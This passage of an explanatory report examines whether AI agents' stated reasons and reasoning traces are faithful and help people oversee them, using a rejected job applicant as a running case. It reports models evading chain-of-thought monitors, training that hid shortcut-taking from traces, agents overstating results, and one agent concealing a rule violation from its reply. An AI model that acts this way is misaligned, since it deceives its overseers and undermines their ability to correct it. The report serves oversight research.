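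The same comparison can be read less favorably. Explanations of the GPT-5 family scored 35.9% when the models explained themselves and 31.7% when outsiders explained them. In every family, outsiders who had seen only the question and the answer gave explanations with close to 90% or more of the predictive value of self-explanations. By this measure, most of what a self-explanation offers is a competent guess about why something would give that answer. The small remainder seems to be real self-knowledge, which makes "no access" too strong a claim but is a weak basis for telling someone why she lost a job.

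Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to testing explanations by altering the input and observing the output. Models can give different answers to the same question, and a missing comma can change a prediction. When the answer changes for such reasons, the change is wrongly counted against the explanation. Using real records, as Mayne and colleagues did, and estimating the effect of randomness partly answers this objection, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer changed because of the altered fact or the wording.

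The hopeful and sceptical studies seem to conflict largely because they measure different things. An agent that settles on an answer before writing out its reasons may still give the real ones, just as a committee can make up its mind in the first minute and later record the criteria it actually used. And even if an agent's stated criteria predict its decisions well on average, they may not have decided a particular case.

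| Test | What researchers do | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Plant a cue that changes the answer | The trace mentions that cue | Whether it also mentions influences nobody planted |
| Edited reasoning | Shorten or corrupt the trace | The answer depends on the written text | Whether the text means what it appears to mean |
| Prediction test | See whether an explanation helps an observer foresee other answers | The explanation conveys the model's usual criteria | Whether those criteria decided this case |
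| Internal readings | Detect the answer forming inside the model | The text and the answer develop together | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones |

### Useful to a monitor is not the same as faithful

The company that runs the recruiting agent may only need a trace that lets someone notice when the agent is about to do something wrong, rather than a perfect account of the model's computation. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a person or another model can detect a particular behaviour from the trace and the output. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa, and present two experiments.

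In the first study, a model examined computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied the written step "this code has a vulnerability". Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is some evidence that the stated step played a part in the verdict. The researchers then gave a panel of three language models the code, the reasoning trace, the verdict and a reference answer, and asked it to grade the analysis. The panel graded 42% of the analyses correctly, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. Across the three models whose work it graded, the panel marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, even though it had the reference answers.

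The second experiment used misleading claims of authority, such as a professor's supposed support for a wrong answer. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases, including those in which the claim had not swayed the model. Checking only the final answer would have worked equally well, so the reasoning trace added nothing. The researchers also tried seven times to find where in the model the claim had its effect, but every attempt failed, and it remained unknown whether the traces were faithful.

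Li, Ma and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about a reasoning trace to list which links in the chain they have tested and which they have assumed. In their example, a university that audits a tutoring assistant with this evidence could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but should not show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. A company with the same evidence about a recruiting agent could likewise use the monitor in similar cases, but should not show applicants the trace as an account of how the agent reached its decision.

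Li, Ma and colleagues also distinguish four things an observer might see: the model's internal activity, the raw trace, a processed version such as the provider's summary, and the explanation on the user's screen. Each step away from the model can lose information. A summary may drop hedging and changes of mind, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test those later steps, but Young's gap between 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers fits their concern. Some products in the AI Agent Index show users only summarised reasoning. The applicant is even further from the model, because she receives only an email.

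There is still an argument that raw traces should be useful. If a model cannot do a task without writing out the steps, the information it needs must appear somewhere in the writing. Google DeepMind's alignment team points out in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that this argument shows that the information exists, not that people can understand it. Models do tend to write in ordinary language, because they learned from it. The argument also applies only to tasks that models cannot do without written steps, and that set is shrinking.

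### What developers report about current models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and its traces less often contain incriminating information. When OpenAI told the model to avoid detection in tests, monitors missed some of its misconduct. The overview also reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, but OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the trace.

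According to the fuller document on Astra, quoted by Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the set of tasks the model can do without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Davies and Bearman found related concerns at the other two leading developers. Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still considers the model's reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Its audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, although less of it in the more powerful models.

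Google also has an example of how training can damage a trace. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a high score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

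Anyone who read only the traces would have concluded that the problem was going away. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. A company that buys or adapts an agent and rewards it for reasoning that looks good to reviewers may get better-looking reasoning while the agent's conduct stays the same or gets worse.

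Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose, using five indicators: whether qualified outsiders can see raw traces and relevant details of the model's design, whether the reasoning is readable, whether it is faithful, how often monitors catch harmful behaviour, and how much the trace helps them catch it. They rated all three developers "partial" on the first four and "full" on the last. None of the three publishes a set of faithfulness tests that covers the main ways a trace can fail. Anthropic and OpenAI test faithfulness differently, so their results are not comparable, and Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness tests systematically in its safety reports.

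Developers want to catch dangerous behaviour, so they are probably right to measure first how much the trace helps a monitor. An employer who wants to give applicants reasons needs the faithfulness results, but cannot find them in a comparable form. Outsiders can rarely check the published figures because they don't have the traces. Even a comparison that sounds reassuring may need context. According to Davies and Bearman, Google found that Argon has no more control over its written reasoning than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. But Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this kind of control than any current model.

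### Agents that misreport their own work

An agent's stated reason is hard to check because it describes something that happened inside a model. Reports of what an agent did should be easier to check, but agents get those wrong too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which Epoch AI could tell because it had measured results to compare them with.

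In another case, the trace was more accurate than the agent's reply to the user. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. Its instructions contained a clear rule. The trace shows that the model identified the rule and a way to comply with it, broke the rule anyway, and considered how to keep this out of its reply, which did not mention the violation. This is one forum post about one agent, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that even an imperfect trace can be useful, since a developer who read it would have found a problem that the reply hid from the user.

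In these cases, unlike the payroll applicant's, someone can check the agent's claims about results or actions against measurements or a log of what it did. No such record exists for claims about its motives. People need to trust an agent's account of itself less when more of its report consists of things they can look up.

### The answer to "why was I rejected?"

The recruiting agent told the payroll applicant that other candidates had more payroll experience. If a researcher applied the prediction test to the ranking step alone and entered six years in the blank field, the applicant would presumably move up the list, as the reply implies. The reply is a fairly good account of how the model ranks people.

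The result changes if the test starts from her CV. Someone who believed the reply would predict that another two years in payroll would improve her chances. But the extraction would lose those dates too, so the decision would not change. Whether the explanation counts as faithful therefore depends on whether the test covers only the model or the whole agent, which rejected her.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest judging explanations partly by whether they help people take effective action, and add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. If the applicant follows the reply, for example, she might spend two years gaining experience she already has, when she needs to put her CV into a single column.

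The reply also leaves out the recruiter's offhand preference for German, which the recruiter never meant as a requirement. A preference from the person in charge resembles the hints that invite agreement, which the models Young tested failed to mention almost half the time. If the applicant never hears about the preference, she cannot point out that the job advertisement didn't ask for German.

None of the studies tests exactly what happened to her. The models that Mayne and colleagues examined wrote the answer and the explanation together, while the recruiting agent may explain itself days later without its trace, much like the outside model in their comparison. That model did almost as well on average, but a good average doesn't rule out a misleading explanation for any one applicant. If about 7% of explanations were highly misleading here too, which nobody has shown, around 12 of the 170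 rejected applicants would get a highly misleading explanation that reads like all the others.

The agent could give the applicant a more defensible answer by reporting the information it had, without claiming to know why it decided. It could write that its record of her application showed no German and no dated payroll work, and that its criteria required German and five years in payroll. A recruiter can check each statement against the file, and the applicant would see at once which one was wrong.

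## Do explanations help people catch an agent's mistakes?

The recruiter could check the agent's statements against the payroll applicant's file, but a good explanation may make checking seem unnecessary. Whether an explanation helps people notice errors is a separate question from whether it accurately reflects how the model produced its output. Researchers study error detection by showing people a mix of correct and incorrect outputs, varying what appears alongside them, and recording which ones people accept.

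### Why trust ratings are not enough

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as users accepting incorrect recommendations from a language model. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Researchers can observe reliance because it is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude that they mostly measure by asking people.

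Suppose an agent screens 100 applicants and gets 20 of them wrong. An explanation that persuades the recruiter to accept all 100 decisions would get excellent trust ratings and let all 20 mistakes through. Studies of older AI systems found a similar problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct. It also cites a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability without improving their decisions. People still could not tell which answers with the same score were wrong.

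### Five ways to present an answer

For their experiment, Palod and colleagues needed people who could follow an explanation but could not easily check the answer themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates. Each participant judged whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each right judgement.

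There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation giving reasons why it might be correct and why it might be wrong. Another model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations afterwards.

The main measure is the share of accepted answers that were in fact wrong:

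False trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct)

| Shown with the answer | Answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% |

The group without explanations had the highest false trust. This sits awkwardly with the paper's summary, which holds that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues put the high figure down to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right from wrong when they had only the answer. That may be so, but the formula also plays a part. Let C be the share of correct answers that people accept and W the share of wrong answers that they accept.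 Because half the answers were wrong,

False trust = W / (W + C)

False trust can therefore fall when people accept more correct answers, even if they also accept more wrong ones, so it helps to look at C and W separately.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted (C) | Wrong answers accepted (W) | Accuracy | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | not asked |
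| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

People given one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than people given none, but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more correct answers. Reasoning traces hardly changed how many wrong answers people accepted. The share of wrong answers accepted (W) can also be calculated from the share of correct answers accepted (C) and accuracy, as W = 1 + C − 2 × accuracy. Another table in the paper gives slightly different values for C and accuracy, which put W at about 53% with no explanation and 55% with traces, so it is uncertain which of these two groups accepted more wrong answers.

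Palod and colleagues compared each group only with the two-sided group, and only two differences in accuracy or acceptance reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017), and the odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with no explanation (p = 0.032). Neither result would meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that a standard correction for four comparisons requires. The experiment also doesn't establish that traces or one-sided explanations are worse than no explanation, because it didn't compare either with the group that had none.

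The two-sided format still looks like the best of the five, though the gain is modest. People who read both sides were about 60% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing, and accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The firmest result is that people rated one-sided explanations the most helpful, significantly more so than two-sided ones. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings would therefore pick the format with which people accepted the most wrong answers.

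Two-sided explanations take longer to read, since each side could be up to 250 words, as long as a whole one-sided explanation. They may also unsettle people who don't need them. Participants who said they knew the solution at once were right 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% with a two-sided one. For those who thought they might solve the problem given time, the figures were 47.4% and 64.0%. These comparisons use only part of the answers, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that the extra reading is worthwhile mainly for people who partly know the subject.

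A recruiter is often in that position. But an argument against rejection would help the payroll applicant only if the model wrote it from her CV instead of the extracted fields.

### Sources and signs of doubt

Sources let people check an answer without relying on the model's argument for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that sources reduced overreliance on incorrect answers and increased appropriate reliance on correct ones, while explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers.

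People have to be able to open a source for it to help. Kim and colleagues presume that junk sources and broken links would not help. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots and found that answers often mention evidence without providing it. Among the answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Exported records can omit links shown on the original screen, so readers may have seen somewhat more.

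Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. They may have checked other answers on their own, but the records don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. A user who asks "are you sure?" is relying on the system to check its own claim.

Wording that expresses uncertainty takes less effort to read than a source. Biswas and Lin found that it tended to accompany both checking and disagreement, and checking slightly more, but they used records of ordinary conversations, so we can't infer that the wording caused either. A more basic problem, according to Liu and colleagues, is that the uncertainty models express often matches their accuracy poorly. A hedge such as "she may lack experience" would also give the payroll recruiter nothing definite to look up.

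### Reading the plan before the agent acts

An agent's mistake may have consequences before anyone reads an explanation. One remedy is to show people the plan before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the study is a better guide to how people supervise agents than to how often agents fail.

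For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment. Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could approve each action, send the agent written feedback, or fill in the action themselves. Of the four groups, each with 60 to 64 people, one had both kinds of control, two had one kind each, and one had neither. The last four columns of the table show how often the task ended correctly.

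| Task | Original plan (out of 5) | Trust in the plan well placed | No control | Approve steps | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades (high risk) | 2 | 11–27% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (high risk) | 3 | 11–21% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (high risk) | 3 | 3–10% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting (low risk) | 5 | 80–97% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
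| Flight booking (low risk) | 5 | 82–90% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (low risk) | 5 | 75–85% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 50–51% | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Most people used the controls they had. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and they deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times. Of the 124 who could approve actions, 114 intervened at least once. They filled in actions themselves 445 times and sent the agent feedback 254 times.

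Editing the plans had mixed results. It lowered their average quality, because people spoiled some that had been perfect, and significantly fewer alarms ended up correct. It helped with the currency trades, where the agent had put both trades into one step. Each step became a single action, so the agent would carry out only one of the trades. Splitting the step solved the problem, but few people saw the need. The currency task is a rather unfair test of how well people review plans, because the fault came from a rule of this particular system.

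Approving actions helped significantly only with the trip to Japan, where the plan was flawless but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could approve each action but not edit the plan, correct results rose from 6% to 23%. A preview of the plan can't reveal errors the agent makes later, and across the whole study, 235 of the 717 runs with a perfect plan ended badly.

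Neither kind of control made people's trust better placed. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and counted trust as well placed if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. People trusted most plans, so they scored well on perfect plans and badly on imperfect ones. This measure is harsh, because it counted people as mistaken for trusting the credit card plan, which was imperfect but led to a correct payment 78% of the time without any help. When participants were asked about the result of the actions instead, their trust was well placed about 65% of the time in all four groups.

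The likely reason is that the flawed plans looked good. They all had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the request. One participant mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine", and another saw no room for improvement. He and colleagues offer this as a potential explanation but did not test it by varying how tidy the plans looked. The study also cannot show whether people are more careful when more is at stake, because all three high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks had perfect ones. Participants who were more familiar with automatic assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at judging its results.

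Using the controls also took effort. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and both kinds of control made people less confident in the stage they had worked on. People who had both kinds took longer, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the planned thirty.

### Checking what the agent did

Users who skip the plan can still read the trace afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, whose agent operates a web browser and shows its steps with summaries and screenshots.

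In the first study, people used the agent for tasks such as comparing the price of annual passes and daily tickets at the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong result. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of the three worked out the correct answer. One participant who ordered a pizza believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket contained two.

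The second study compared three shorter displays of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The displays were used for different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants took longest with the checklist, averaging 525 seconds compared with about 390 for each of the other displays.

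People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Some felt reassured simply because evidence was provided, and several did not open all the screenshots behind a claim. This limits the case for providing sources, because a link may reassure even readers who save time by not following it.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this with the ordinary display. Accuracy was 77.1% with the linked checklist and 72.9% with the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. With the checklist, participants who found an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who missed one were more confident in their wrong answer, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the checklist's green ticks contributed to this higher confidence.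 The researchers had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so participants saw a tick wherever the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

The checklist has separate marks for "met", "contradicted" and "unknown", and the "unknown" mark would suit the payroll applicant's case very well. But a checklist that followed the recruiting agent's reasoning would show a red cross next to her payroll experience, and would probably list German as a requirement instead of an assumption.

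### When the work looks finished

In programming, researchers can tell exactly whether an agent's work is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each supervise a coding agent through six short tasks. The code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

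They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they had rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people tried to check the code beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of these their efforts were generic, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. In one task, the agent's code was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with cancelled charges would not reveal the fault, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

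Liu and colleagues planted false information in a chatbot's answers to 77 people. Some of those who relied on the chatbot most hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information. People who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully before they began.

Careful supervision takes time. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so making everyone slow down might help less than these figures suggest. Knowledge of the work also mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

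A recent failure may sharpen people's attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. If it holds, a mostly reliable agent will be hard to supervise, because its visible failures will be too rare to keep people attentive.

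### Approval before irreversible steps

Nobody can check every action of an agent and still save much time by using it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers that describe oversight in practice as spot-checking. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for steps that people can't undo, as IMDA recommends and Magentic-UI does.

None of these experiments measured what that kind of approval achieves by itself. The closest evidence is that participants who approved every action in the plan-then-execute study did better on the trip to Japan, but no better on the currency trades or the credit card payment, where approval would seem to matter most. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions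 more than it affected their ability to correct them. Users can therefore be asked to approve a problematic action and still not see what is wrong with it. Dissanayake and colleagues accordingly conclude that leaving final approval to users is not enough to make them meaningfully responsible.

Each request for approval interrupts people, and most participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do other work while the agent ran. When the agent asked for approval, some wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting the action. A stricter option is a cognitive forcing function, which makes people think the problem through before they see the AI's answer. Liu and colleagues warn that such measures add mental effort and may lead people to reject good output.

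The recruiter in the payroll case faces only one irreversible step, the click that sends 170 rejections, so a pause there would add little delay. Its value depends on what the recruiter checks. Opening the ten shortlisted CVs, a generic check, would turn up nothing wrong. The recruiter would probably discover the lost dates within minutes by opening a few rejected applications with an empty payroll field, and the approval screen could list those applications next to the button.

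## How can an agent's conduct be recorded and explained afterwards?

Once the 170 rejections have gone out, it is too late to prevent the mistake about the payroll applicant, but the company may still be able to find it. When she asks why she was rejected, someone has to reconstruct what the agent did with her file. Doing so depends on what the system recorded at the time and on whether anyone can work out the cause from that record.

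### Explaining a run instead of a single prediction

Explaining a chain of actions requires more than knowing which input mattered most at the last step, because an earlier fault may have produced that input. Zhu and colleagues warn that agents that plan in several steps can amplify a small early error, as later tasks depend on it.

Chaduvula and colleagues began their comparison of explanation methods with job advertisements, which models had to sort into IT jobs and others. They changed the text slightly and checked whether SHAP and LIME still ranked the words in a similar order. The rankings before and after the change had a correlation of 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies, but only 0.61 for a small neural network. These older methods were therefore not especially stable even on the kind of task they were designed for, and a stable ranking can still be consistently wrong.

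The main benchmark for agents was TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks in which an agent searches for, rebooks or cancels flights through software interfaces. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, completed 28 tasks and failed 22. GPT-5 then reviewed the execution trace of each run, without being given the outcome, and marked which of six rules the agent had broken.

| Rule | Broken in failed runs | Broken in successful runs |
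|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the current state | 53% | 19% |
| Act in line with the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Follow the plan | 21% | 13% |
| Notice errors and recover | 68% | 68% |
| Choose a suitable tool | 26% | 29% |
| Use tools correctly | 32% | 45% |

An agent loses track of state when its memory no longer matches the facts, for example because it is still relying on an outdated condition. This fault was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with it succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

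The percentages imply 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, which doesn't match the 22 failures and 28 successes the paper reports elsewhere. If three failed runs were miscounted as successes, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.5, so the pattern would still hold. The pattern did not appear on the second benchmark, AssistantBench, which has 33 web-based tasks, but the agent succeeded only twice there, too few for a useful comparison.

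The trace checks can identify which rule was broken in a particular run, which SHAP could not do. The comparison was slightly uneven, though, because Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each run to six yes-or-no marks before applying SHAP, which removed the order of the steps. A broken rule also may not be the reason a run failed. Agents misused tools more often in successful runs, perhaps because they were attempting more complicated things. Chaduvula and colleagues describe their conclusions as mainly correlational.

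*I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026) argues that a well-designed agent system may be more trustworthy than a lone model because it exposes interfaces, the points where one part passes its output to the next. In the recruiting agent, the lost dates show up at one of these interfaces as a blank field between extraction and ranking. A single model that read the CV and returned "reject" would have left nothing comparable to inspect.

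### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Raza and colleagues propose a standard record for each decision, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which the system assembles from logs it kept while running. The packet starts with the decision and a short summary of the agent's plan, with the main steps, the points where the agent chose between options, and the options it rejected. It then lists the tools the agent called, with their inputs, outputs and errors.

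Evidence references identify each document the agent used and give its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so an auditor can tell whether the CV now on file is the one the agent read. The policy and fairness fields list any safeguards the run triggered and any measured gap between groups of people. Signatures and timestamps show who issued the packet and when. The last field gives estimates of energy use, carbon emissions and the number of computing steps.

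Before the decision takes effect, a program checks the packet. It releases the decision only if all of these conditions hold:

- The packet has valid signatures, and its hashes match the logs.
- Agreement between plan and trace ≥ τ
- Gap between groups ≤ ε

The organisation sets the thresholds τ and ε. If a condition fails, the program flags the decision, notifies a person and reverses what the agent has done. An email can't be reversed, so the program has to run the check before the recruiting agent sends one.

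The published pseudo-code doesn't define the agreement score. One simple version would be

A = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

where P is the set of steps the agent planned and T is the set of steps in the trace. An agent that plans five steps and takes exactly those five scores 1. If it also contacts a former employer, which was not in the plan, it scores 5/6, or about 0.83, and a threshold of 0.9 would stop the decision.

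Raza and colleagues have not tested the packet in a deployed system or with users, and leave that to future work. Chaduvula and colleagues use a simpler version with three parts: the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and signs of how reliable it is. They use it to organise their analysis, so their results don't show whether a packet helps anyone find a fault.

### The payroll applicant's packet

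Here is how the packet might look for the payroll applicant just before her rejection goes out. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Application 117: reject, ranked 94th of 180 |
| Plan summary | Set criteria, extract facts from CVs, rank applicants, get approval for the shortlist, queue rejections. Options rejected: none |
| Tool inputs and outputs | CV extraction. Input: her CV. Output: German "no", payroll start and end dates blank. Errors: none |
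| Evidence references and hashes | Fingerprints of the job description, the recruiter's notes, her CV and the extracted fields |
| Policy and fairness checks | Human approval before sending: given. Gap in shortlisting rates between women and men: 0.02 |
| Signatures and timestamps | Agent and company, with start and end times |
| Resource use | 0.003 kWh |

The check would release this decision. The signatures are valid and the hashes match, because nobody has altered a file. All five planned steps are in the trace, so A = 1. A gap of 0.02 would pass a limit of, say, 0.05. The extraction tool recorded no error because it ran normally and found no dates.

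Comparing the plan with the trace also fails to catch the mistake about German, because the agent turned the recruiter's preference into a requirement while setting the criteria and then followed its plan perfectly. To catch it, the company would have to compare the criteria with the recruiter's notes. The fairness figure doesn't help the applicant either. It measures a gap between groups, so it must come from the whole batch rather than a single rejection, and it would be the same in all 170 packets.

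The packet becomes much more useful when she writes back. An employee who opens it will see blank payroll dates beside a reference to her CV, and can compare the two in a minute. Because every packet has the same structure, the employee can also search for other rejected applicants with blank dates. Some of them probably have the same problem and never complained.

Some fields deserve more confidence than others. Ordinary software records what went into a tool and what came out, but the model may write the plan summary and the list of rejected options, which could then be as unfaithful as any other self-explanation. Raza and colleagues advise treating such accounts as hypotheses and checking them against the logs. For an answer that cites documents, they suggest a simple score:

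A_f = |D_cite ∩ D_ret| / max{1, |D_cite|}

D_cite is the set of documents the answer cites and D_ret is the set the agent retrieved, so the score is the share of cited documents that the agent retrieved. An invented source would lower the score. But a reply to the applicant that cited her extracted fields and the ranking would score 1 and still be wrong about her experience.

### Testing which step changed the result

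The packet records that the dates were blank and that the agent rejected her, but not that the blank dates led to the rejection. Roth and colleagues call for system-level explanations, which would supply this link by showing how each tool's results influenced what the agent did next. Their survey still lists faithful explanation of such systems as an open problem.

Raza and colleagues describe a way to test for influence. Someone changes one step, replays the rest of the run and compares the outcomes:

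Δₜ = d(O(T), O(T∖t))

O(T) is the outcome with the full set of tool results T, and O(T∖t) is the outcome after removing or replacing one result, t. The function d measures how much the two outcomes differ. The same test works on the agent's memory or its plan.

Suppose the company replays the ranking on a copy of the system that cannot send email, and gets these invented results:

| Change before the replay | Her rank | Result |
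|---|---|---|
| None | 94th | Rejected |
| Restore her payroll dates | 38th | Rejected |
| Make German a preference again | 61st | Rejected |
| Both | 6th | Shortlisted |

If d measures only whether she was rejected, changing either step alone gives a difference of zero. Raza and colleagues would conclude that neither step was necessary. That is true in a narrow sense, because either fault alone was enough to keep her off the shortlist, but an investigator could easily and wrongly conclude that neither fault mattered. Comparing her rank instead of the result would reveal the faults, and so would changing both steps together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten suspect steps have 1,023 combinations, so the investigator needs some idea of which combinations to try.

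An agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation, so an investigator needs several replays of each version unless they can hold the randomness and the other tool results fixed. Replays also require the model that made the original decision, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time someone complains.

Access to a model's internal activity may not make its behaviour easier to explain. In tests using CHIVE, a pipeline for finding explanations of model behaviour, Anthropic gave AI agents a transcript and asked them to judge a claim that a specific edit to the prompt would change what the model did. Some agents could also use tools that read the model's internal activity, but none of these beat an agent that had only the transcript. Current tools therefore added nothing to the transcript on this task, though the result doesn't show that a transcript is enough.

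### When a language model tells the story

Few applicants would want a packet, so a company will probably ask a language model to turn it into a letter. Cano Cordoba (2026), in *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time*, sees real advantages in this because language models can answer follow-up questions, adapt to the reader and put technical results into ordinary words. They also tend to invent things, avoid conflict and oversimplify, which is a problem when the company has to tell an applicant that it made a mistake.

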